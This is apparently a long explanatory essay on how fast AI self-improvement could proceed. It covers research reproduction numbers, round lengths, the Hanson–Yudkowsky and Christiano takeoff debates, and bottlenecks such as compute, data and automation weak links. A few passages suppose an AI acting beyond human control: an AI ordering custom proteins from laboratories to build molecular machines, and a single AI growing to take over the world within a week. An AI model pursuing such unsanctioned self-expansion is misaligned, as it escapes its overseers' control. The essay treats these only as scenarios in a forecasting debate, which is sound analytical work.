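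Burtsev (2026) defines a similar reproduction number for AI research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. It equals the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring, multiplied by the share of that gain that reaches the next system and divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If the possible gain is 3, half of it reaches the next system and the difficulty term is 1, the number is 1.5 and improvements build on each other. If only 30% reaches the next system because human review is slow, the number falls to 0.9.

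In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing this number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a company has crossed the threshold, and it may cross before anyone notices an acceleration. The threshold also doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability, so a seed AI could cross it while still far below human level in most fields, or never cross it.

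Companies can also cross the threshold together. Suppose an improvement at either of two similar companies leads to further improvements worth 0.8 times as much at that company and 0.4 times as much at its rival. Each company's own reproduction number is 0.8, too low to sustain the acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. A forecast that covers only one company may therefore miss much of the feedback.

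### Generation time

Knowing that AI has crossed a threshold isn't enough to predict how fast it will then grow. In the Chicago reactor, each neutron led to 1.0006 others on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

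In AI, the comparable delay is the generation time, which is how long one round of the self-improvement loop takes. A new training method helps with further research only after someone has trained a model with it. The growth equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped with research.

If every round doubles A, ten rounds raise it 1,024-fold. The time this takes depends entirely on the length of the rounds:

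| Length of each round | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| One day | 10 days |
| Three months | 2.5 years |
| Two years | 20 years |
| Two years at first, then 10% shorter each time | 13 years |
| Two years at first, then halving until it reaches three months | 5 years and 3 months |
| Two years at first, then halving every time | Just under 4 years |

The last row is based on an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computer chips had been doubling in speed about every two years, and Solomonoff imagined that AI took over designing them. Once the chips were twice as fast, the AI would think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, then the next in six months. The doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so the speed would become infinite by the end of the fourth year.

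The example is mainly useful for showing what has to happen for the rounds to keep shrinking. For the tenth doubling, the AI would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in less than a day and a half. Ord adds that past doublings have needed more and more labour and money, so AI researchers who work twice as fast wouldn't necessarily halve the time.

Ord used such cases to work out when a singularity is possible if improvement comes in separate rounds. Two conditions must both hold:

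- The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into a finite time.
- A has no upper limit, so enough rounds would take it past any level.

Rounds that each last half as long as the one before meet the condition on time. Rounds that last a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on do not, because their total length grows without limit. The size of the gain in each round matters little. A can reach infinity in a finite time even if every round adds the same small amount, as long as the rounds shrink fast enough, but it cannot do so if the rounds have a minimum length, however large the gains.

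Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four rounds. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity by the end of the first round, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. The step-by-step growth is still very fast, but the four rounds would take a year if each lasted three months, and eight years if each lasted two years.

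Ord thinks the generation time for the whole process is very unlikely to get close to zero. The software around a model can change in seconds, but changing only that software would probably soon stop producing gains. Training a better model takes months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He therefore considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity to be the normal case rather than a mathematical curiosity.

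He describes one plausible course for an intelligence explosion. At first, A grows exponentially at the pace human researchers can manage. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again but much faster, until A levels off as it approaches some limit. A model with p above 1 might fit the stage when the rounds are shrinking but badly overestimate growth in the next stage.

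Burtsev's model leads to a similar speed limit. A company's extra gains can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much effort it puts in. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, they can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. With a one-month cycle, the limit is about 130-fold a year.

Ord also points out that growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is faster than exponential but doesn't show that A is heading for a singularity. Without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve, forecasters can't confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period, because later returns may be better or worse. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the rounds could get.

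A takeoff without a singularity could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### From efficiency to superintelligence

Even an accurate forecast of A would not give the date of superintelligence, because A measures how much research an AI workforce can do, not how intelligent each AI is. A thousandfold rise in A could mean that the same AI costs a thousandth as much to run. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". For example, Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

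Ord regards the efficiency models as something like a lower bound on the speed of progress, since a larger workforce of AI researchers could work on building a more intelligent AI whenever that was more useful. But nobody knows how much gains in intelligence would help compared with gains in efficiency. If one brilliant researcher can make discoveries that a million mediocre ones can't, gains in intelligence would speed up research more than the models imply. Intelligence may also be much harder to increase than efficiency, which would slow progress.

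The lack of an agreed scale for intelligence also makes its growth hard to describe. In chess, for example, an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, as measured by the odds of winning. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, becoming ten times better each decade. A claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, or faster, therefore means little without a stated scale.

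Some measures can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI's error rate falls from one task in 100 to one in 1,000 and then one in 10,000, the average number of tasks between mistakes rises tenfold each time, and it would become infinite if the AI stopped making mistakes. Yet the AI's accuracy has only risen from 99% to 99.9% and then 99.99%, and it can never exceed 100%. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, is partly similar. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas.

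The estimate also depends on how broad the gains are. Ord notes that unlimited compute might not help a system excel in fields where no simple rule can rate its answers. If so, an AI workforce could become a thousand times as efficient at improving training code and still not be a superintelligence, because it would remain worse than people in fields such as diplomacy and law.

The opposite error is also possible. Even if a thousandfold rise in A leaves a weak seed AI far short of superintelligence, the same rise might turn a workforce of expert-level AIs into a collective superintelligence without making any single copy smarter.

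## Arguments for a takeoff of days or months

The growth equation allows a takeoff of months or of decades, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well. People who expect a very short takeoff have mostly relied on more general arguments about how one improvement leads to another and how AI differs from a human brain. Yudkowsky developed most of these arguments between 2002 and 2013, when he pictured an AI made of code that it could read and rewrite. Companies now build AI by training neural networks, so some of his premises fit current systems better than others.

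### The ladder

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder. An AI that reaches one rung may see new improvements from there. If these are enough to get it to the next rung, the effect of the first improvement includes everything that follows from it. A small change could then carry an AI a very long way without further help from its programmers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky added that slow, steady self-improvement should be rare. An AI would either get stuck or start improving quickly, because continued slow progress would move it towards the point where progress became fast.

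Hanson gave the main reply in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself explosively.) He pointed out that growth usually depends on dozens of factors, many of which speed each other up, yet the result is nearly always ordinary exponential growth. Anyone can get a curve that goes to infinity by modeling only two such factors and leaving out diminishing returns.

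Hanson's example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

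Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop of using better tools to build better tools was not recursive enough, because the tools left the team's brains unchanged, whereas a seed AI would improve the intelligence doing the work. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that each improvement would be enough to make the next one possible. In 2002 Yudkowsky had written that he had no idea how fast progress would be once an AI could continue without its programmers.

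### No natural stop at human level

Yudkowsky also argued that AI would not stay near human level for long, although in 1998 he had allowed that it might do so for up to ten years. In *Levels of Organization*, he reasoned that humans are just the first primates clever enough to build a culture, and that nothing suggests intelligence becomes harder to raise at exactly that point. Because an AI would have different hardware and different designers, he thought a limit at our level would be too great a coincidence.

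In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also guessed that the thinking part of science could go at least 1,000 times faster if researchers stopped chasing false leads and clinging to silly ideas. Hanson replied that noticing a flaw is much easier than fixing it. For example, he said, a person can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

The coincidence argument works well against a permanent ceiling at human level, but it is a weaker guide to timing, because AI could take years to pass through the human range without meeting any barrier. Progress with current methods may also slow in that range, because language models learn much of what they know from text that people wrote. However, training by trial and error has already taken them well beyond what that text taught them in parts of mathematics.

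Yudkowsky was right that AI would not have a humanlike balance of abilities. But this unevenness makes AI less likely to pass through human level suddenly, since a system that is superhuman at proving theorems may still be worse than most people at learning on the job.

### The comparison with evolution

Human evolution provides some evidence that improvements in intelligence don't quickly become harder. Yudkowsky saw no sign that each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains had taken evolution ten times as long as the last. The improvements didn't require vastly more hardware either, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution made them through random changes, without foresight. Yudkowsky argued that if such a process could make steady gains, an AI that became more intelligent with each gain should make them faster and faster.

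One objection is that we would not be here if evolution had failed to produce intelligence, so its success may make the task look easier than it was. Yudkowsky answered with an example about lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes much longer. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the moderately hard locks as on the nearly impossible ones. Similarly, if intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The few million years between early hominids and modern humans are too short to be likely to include one, although earlier periods could have.

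Another objection is that people outperform chimpanzees mainly because we have language and can accumulate knowledge, an advantage that a species gains only once. Yudkowsky accepted that our ancestors had crossed some thresholds of this kind but suspected that others remained.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) raises a more damaging objection. It argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so some simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute, compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales leap when it finally does. AI companies are already looking for anything that makes their systems more useful, so they should leave fewer such leaps for later. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that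 the curve should look somewhat different when designers are aiming for general ability.

The comparison counts against the idea that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, at least up to human level, but it provides little evidence about speed. The essay uses a deliberately crude conversion in which the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans, as a share of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, correspond to roughly one year of the history of AI research. Even taken literally, this gives a year rather than a few days.

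### A sudden addition of hardware

An AI project can add computers overnight, far faster than evolution could enlarge the brain. Yudkowsky noted that our ancestors' prefrontal cortex took about five million years to grow sixfold relative to that of other primates. At the rate computers were improving in 2002, computing power would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might not have to wait for better computers, because it could raise the money for hundreds of times as much hardware. Suppose an AI needs ten years of computing to work out its next set of improvements. With 500 times as many computers, it would need about a week if the work divided perfectly. A better algorithm would then also bring a larger gain, since it would run on all the new machines.

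This argument works best for a small project that can access a lot of unused computing power. Today's leading developers already train their models on some of the largest clusters in the world, and nobody could supply them with 500 times as many chips at short notice. If half of a company's chips serve customers, moving that half to research only doubles the research supply. Yudkowsky considered a case like this and could not rule it out. He replied that an AI using a lot of hardware inefficiently has more to gain from better algorithms.

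He imagined that the AI would next learn to predict protein structures, order custom proteins from laboratories that could deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build molecular machines that make faster processors. AlphaFold has since become superhuman at predicting protein structures, but no such machines have followed. A superintelligence might still manage the remaining steps.

### Fast thinkers and many copies

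A computer chip performs billions of steps a second, one after another, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Yudkowsky's calculation that, at that speed, the roughly 2,400 years between Socrates and Turing would take about 21 hours. A company could also start another copy of a trained AI as soon as it had a free chip, whereas a human scientist takes decades to raise and train.

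Adding copies of an AI, however, doesn't have the same effect as making it faster. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Yudkowsky wrote that 10,000 researchers working for one year can't do what 100 researchers do in 100 years, although the total work is the same. Some discoveries can't be started on until others are complete. Current AI is much easier to copy than to run at extreme speed, since language models write faster than people but nowhere near a million times faster.

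Fast thinkers may also have to wait for the rest of the world. Yudkowsky gave the example of astronomers, who would still be held back by limited telescope time if they thought twice as fast. But he also noted that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited more by tired researchers than by scarce equipment. In AI research, faster thinking speeds up the design of an experiment but not the training run that tests it.

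By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a key factor in an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would matter more.

### One AI or a whole industry

Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that a single AI would grow from insignificance to being able to take over the world within about a week. He estimated that this would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or a doubling about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky corrected him in the debate, saying that he expected it to take some years to bring an AI to the critical point, and wrote that a two-year takeoff would "still carry the weight of the argument".

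They disagreed more deeply about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson thought a system's abilities came mostly from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it contained, and less from its overall architecture. He expected many developers to build up this content together, using common standards and copying or buying each other's improvements. To get far ahead, one project would need a long series of powerful insights that nobody else had. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it only about a million times as effective, which Hanson considered far too little.

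This objection is only to one AI pulling ahead. Hanson accepted that AI as a whole might grow very quickly. Based on past economic transitions, he thought the world economy might shift within several years to growing 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. Companies now use broadly similar designs and train them on enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content and shared methods. But Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is fairly close to how developers build language models. Yudkowsky had expected progress to come from a deep understanding of intelligence, and had rejected neural networks for his own work. By 2013 he had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view, partly because chess programs had improved faster once their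 developers shared code.

### Continuous progress can still be fast

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. He therefore expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre version would already speed up research, and slightly better versions would speed it up a little more. Progress would accelerate, but there would be no single moment when self-improvement began.

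Yudkowsky replied that small differences can have very large effects in a feedback loop. In a nuclear reactor, multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same, but after 10,000 rounds the first reduces the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of what it was, and the second increases it about 22,000-fold. But a difference this large takes thousands of rounds to develop. Neutrons get through them very quickly, while 10,000 rounds of three months each would take 2,500 years.

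Yudkowsky also objected that mediocre self-improvement might not come years before the great kind. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought the gap might be only a month, or even an hour. Experience so far favours Christiano. Google's AlphaEvolve made small improvements to the training of its own underlying models in 2025, and AI has continued to help with AI research since then without taking it over, so the mediocre stage has already lasted more than a year.

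AI could improve very quickly even without a sudden jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Steady progress on one measure can also look sudden on another. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, few people would notice the year it rose from 5 to 15, but the year it rose from 66 to 200 would transform society. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

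### From editing code to training successors

The fastest scenarios assume that an AI can improve itself within minutes. In a live 2011 debate with Hanson, included in their book, Yudkowsky said that the purest and fastest intelligence explosion would probably come from an AI rewriting its own source code.

Yudkowsky explained why short rounds matter by comparing two investments. One grows 100-fold in a year, while the other grows by 0.1% every hour, which compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI should therefore prefer making many small changes to its code over waiting for a new chip factory.

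If each round instead takes three months because it requires a long training run, four gains of 0.1% add up to only 0.4% in a year. To match the 6,300-fold growth, each new model would have to be about nine times as good as the last.

| Premise | AI written as code | AI trained as a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can understand its own design | Yes, if it is a good enough programmer | Yes for the training code, but hardly at all for the weights |
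| Changes take effect within minutes | Yes | Only changes to prompts, tools and other surrounding software |
| Better software needs no new chips | Yes | Yes, but testing ideas and training successors use up existing chips |
| The AI can quickly expand onto far more hardware | Yes, if it starts small | Much less so if it already uses a company's largest clusters |
| People can copy a finished AI | Yes | Yes, if they have enough chips to run the copies |

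An AI can improve the software around its model without retraining the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its test scores this way, but such gains may soon run out if the model stays fixed. Developers could also use better training methods to shorten each round of improvement. If training became ten times as efficient, a three-month run would take nine days, but the resulting model would be no more capable than one from the longer run. Developers would therefore have to choose between a faster round and a better successor.

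### Millions of AI researchers

In the modern argument for a short takeoff, AI speeds up AI research without having to edit itself. Once AI can do the work of a good AI researcher, a company could run millions of copies on the chips it already has. The copies would look for better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more copies, or better ones. Progress could speed up within months because the company would not have to build a factory or a data centre first.

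This argument is stronger than the older ones because it fits the way companies build AI today. Software has been improving quickly, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could have 20 million AI researchers. The argument's main weakness is again compute, since the acceleration could fade if the researchers had to share chips with their experiments. Yudkowsky's point about 10,000 researchers also applies, since a million copies can test many ideas at once but can't use an experiment's result before it finishes.

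Yudkowsky's recent position is less specific about speed than his early work. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, answers, "It isn't clear." Small adjustments to current methods might be enough to produce AIs that build slightly smarter AIs, and so on up to superintelligence, or researchers may first need another insight as important as those behind earlier breakthroughs. As of July 2025, AIs still struggled with long-term memory and consistent planning. Yudkowsky and Soares expected researchers to overcome such obstacles but gave no timetable. This is still the ladder argument, except that each AI now builds a successor instead of rewriting itself, and it is compatible with a takeoff of several years.

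### What "days" would require

If a takeoff requires a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, finishing within a week means doubling every 17 hours, and finishing within six months means doubling every 18 days. If even one training run took a month, the takeoff could not finish within a week, but it could still finish within six months. With six such runs in that time, each model would have to be about 3.2 times as good as the one before.

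A takeoff of days would require most of the gains to come from changes that work almost immediately, such as better software around the model or a way for it to update its own weights as it runs. Together, these gains would have to be enough to reach superintelligence on the chips the AI already had. The AI would also need to tell good changes from bad ones within hours, without long experiments or human review.

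A takeoff of months would require only training runs of a few weeks and successors that are each several times better at AI research than the last. This progress would be much faster than anything companies have achieved so far, but it would not require a new kind of AI. A takeoff of days probably would, unless it is measured from when the AI is already close to superintelligence.

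## Reasons a seed AI might need decades

A takeoff of months is possible only if nothing outside the AI delays the self-improvement loop for long. Several things might, either by slowing progress from the start or by stalling it after a period of rapid gains. Slow progress in AI's abilities is different from slow adoption, since a company could have a superintelligence in its data centre while most hospitals and law firms still worked as they do today.

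### A weak start

While people do nearly all of the work of improving an AI, a better AI hardly speeds up progress. If AI contributes 1% of a laboratory's research effort and the human effort stays constant, AI's contribution has to double about 6.6 times to match the human effort. That takes 13 years if it doubles every two years, or two and a half years if it doubles every 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. A seed AI that starts with a millionth of the human effort needs about 20 doublings, or 40 years at the slower pace.

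Eurisko rewrote some of its own rules more than 40 years ago, and people still direct AI research. So an early seed AI can come decades before a mature one, but this gap doesn't measure one continuous takeoff, because language models did not develop from Eurisko.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough estimate of how far current AI is from sustaining its own acceleration. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If the returns to research effort are 1, those 0.065 points must raise research productivity by 1% for the acceleration to sustain itself, or about 15% per point. The paper estimates the actual gain at around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and suggests it has been rising.

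The main reply is that the weak stage is ending. One sign of this is that Anthropic's AI completes a growing share of work with little supervision. A weak start would still be the main obstacle if new models kept scoring higher on the index but each extra point added no more to research productivity than it does now.

### Ideas become harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much more research each advance takes as the easy discoveries run out. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Gains in farming and medicine also took more research than before.

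This is less discouraging for a seed AI than it sounds. Chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of researchers supported about five doublings of density. If denser chips had supplied proportionally more researchers, progress would have sped up enormously. Instead, the industry had to hire people, and their number grew slowly.

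For AI software, the figures are closer to the threshold. The compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so researchers are still finding ways to improve efficiency. But the leading companies' staff and compute have each grown about threefold a year, roughly as fast as efficiency. The economists therefore set the returns to research effort at 1 in their rough calculation. If the true value is well below 1, progress would slow even in a fully automated laboratory, and the takeoff could last for decades.

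Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute. If AI cut one part's compute to zero, the total would halve, and all further savings would have to come from the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

Companies may soon have the data to check Forethought's reply that a growing AI workforce could outweigh these diminishing returns. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, although the starting share was probably tiny. If the agents' work keeps multiplying while training efficiency still improves only about threefold a year, then either ideas are getting harder to find about as fast as AI adds researchers, or a shortage of something else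 is slowing progress.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad used evidence of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to criticise the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to become far more intelligent than people. Sustained acceleration is rare, so he thought anyone predicting it needed strong evidence, which he did not find in the arguments of Good, Chalmers or Bostrom.

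Thorstad gave several reasons to expect slower growth. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

He was right that the older arguments mostly assumed the growth their conclusions depended on. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is one such assumption. Economists have since estimated the returns to AI research from data, so the case for acceleration no longer rests on philosophy alone. But the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. The chess example is weaker, because a steady rise in Elo rating means the odds of winning grow exponentially.

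His objection is also compatible with a fairly short takeoff, since a single tenfold speed-up would fit 50 years of ordinary progress into five, even if progress did not accelerate further.

### Compute for experiments

A shortage of chips for experiments could hold back an AI workforce. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, for instance through better experimental design. If it is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing.

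Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their first model, which counts raw compute, gave 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. Their second model, which counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

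The two models disagree because the first measures the price of a unit of compute, while the second measures the price of an experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run. Suppose that, relative to a researcher's wage, compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run grows 100-fold. The experiment then becomes ten times as expensive. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute over the same period. In the first model, it is switching to something that has become cheaper, so compute and researchers look like substitutes. In the second, it is spending more on experiments even though they have become more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without them.

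More efficient algorithms don't remove the second kind of bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for small experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion. A company can therefore still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. A constant error in that ratio would matter little, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second result. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so the assumption may be far off.

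Another approach is to borrow an elasticity from the rest of the economy, as Epoch AI does in a passage that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes. A typical estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same elasticity applied to labour and compute in AI research, and the two had equal weight, even unlimited labour would make research only about five times as fast.

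However, the same formula gives absurd results over very large changes. It implies that if the world's only computer were a person with an abacus, modern chips could make AI research at most five times as fast. We therefore can't trust it to predict the effect of a millionfold increase in labour, though this doesn't show that thinking can replace chips. The elasticity may also change along the way. In a forum comment, Whitfill suggested that AI progress could surge until the elasticity fell below 1 and then fizzle out.

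A company could test for this bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. It could more cheaply ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips barely improved the results, compute would be the limit.

Progress would continue even if compute were the bottleneck. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate it grows a thousandfold in under six years. A compute bottleneck is likely to last for decades only if chip production slows, perhaps because of a shortage of power or money. If the stock grew 20% a year, a thousandfold increase would take 38 years.

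### Data and slow feedback from the world

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little new internet text to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding by training models on their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well but doesn't suit medicine, because finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however intelligent the person or machine running the trial.

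*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated this difference with agents that tested hypotheses one at a time. Greater intelligence helped the agents pick promising tests but did not shorten any test. A "superintelligent" agent that deliberately chose the best test 90% of the time finished up to 8.9 times as fast as an ordinary one that did so 10% of the time, close to the theoretical maximum of 9. Even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when tests were 100 times faster, as in software.

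Luuk built the fixed test time into the model, so the simulation doesn't show that real experiments can't be shortened. A superintelligence might run many trials at once, replace some with computer simulations, or learn more from old data. He also accepts that purely digital fields could move much faster.

Slow feedback could therefore leave AI's abilities very uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The narrow ones could accelerate alone, years before AI met the definition of superintelligence. Rapid gains on problems with quick, automatic checks, with no acceleration elsewhere, would be the sign of this.

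### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do some of the work. Suppose AI learns to do 90 days of a 100-day research project instantly, but people still need ten days for the rest. Research is then ten times faster, and improving the automated part further can't speed it up any more.

The limit rises quickly as the human share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for the case where AI has unlimited compute:

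maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, research requires tasks in fixed proportions, which gives the tenfold limit in the example. When σ is higher but still below 1, extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of human work, as when a team runs many experiments instead of thinking carefully about one.

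| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Shortest time for a century of ordinary progress, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 50 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 5 weeks |

If people always kept 10% of the tasks, the takeoff would last more than 20 years only if superintelligence were over 200 years of ordinary research away. If the human share instead halved every year, research could run at up to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 times the old pace, and six years could bring 126 years of progress. How quickly the remaining human tasks disappear therefore matters more than their share at any one time.

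Economists call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this routine calculation very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that the large gains in economic growth will come only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for weak links in the history of American business. They calculated that if nobody had automated any more tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. They had ChatGPT estimate which tasks industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

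They then projected the economy forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until about 2060. These projections cover all the work in an economy, including cooking, construction and nursing. AI research is mostly digital, so it should have fewer weak links, and AI companies have a strong incentive to remove them.

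*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter timeline. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this outcome if automation spread fast enough. However, the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, and weak links might delay that step.

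Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any research field depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. For AI research, nobody has good data on which tasks AI will take over last. Choosing research projects may be one, and companies may deliberately reserve others, such as safety reviews, for people. We would know that human tasks were the limit if projects spent most of their time waiting for people and better AI no longer made the projects shorter.

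### Research that cannot be done in parallel

Even a fully automated laboratory might not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a robot factory trying to double its productivity. However many engineers join the project, they can't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find, install, and test improvements several times over.

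AI research has the same problem, and a million researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating work and learn from one another. To the standard growth models, Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. He describes three possible outcomes:

- It improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, and the usual forecasts stand.
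- It improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, so an explosion still happens, only later.
- It improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth. Automation might then raise the growth rate once, without any continuing acceleration.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their complete records. But their similarity may also slow research. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

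Faster thinking would avoid part of the problem. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that adding more agents doesn't help with truly new ideas, because each insight depends on the one before. But an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in under four days.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed time to work on it. If 10,000 agents achieved little more than 1,000, even with better coordination software, then adding more agents would do little to speed up research. Nobody has yet measured this limit well. It could prevent endless acceleration, but it seems unlikely to stretch a takeoff to decades by itself, because the first few thousand extra researchers would probably speed up research a lot.

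### Training runs and chip factories

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If designing and testing each model took another three months, a takeoff that needed ten new generations of models would last five years. A 20-year takeoff would need 40 generations.

Developers may be able to shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability in less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. If AI did nearly all the research and the time between major models still didn't fall, training would be a likely cause.

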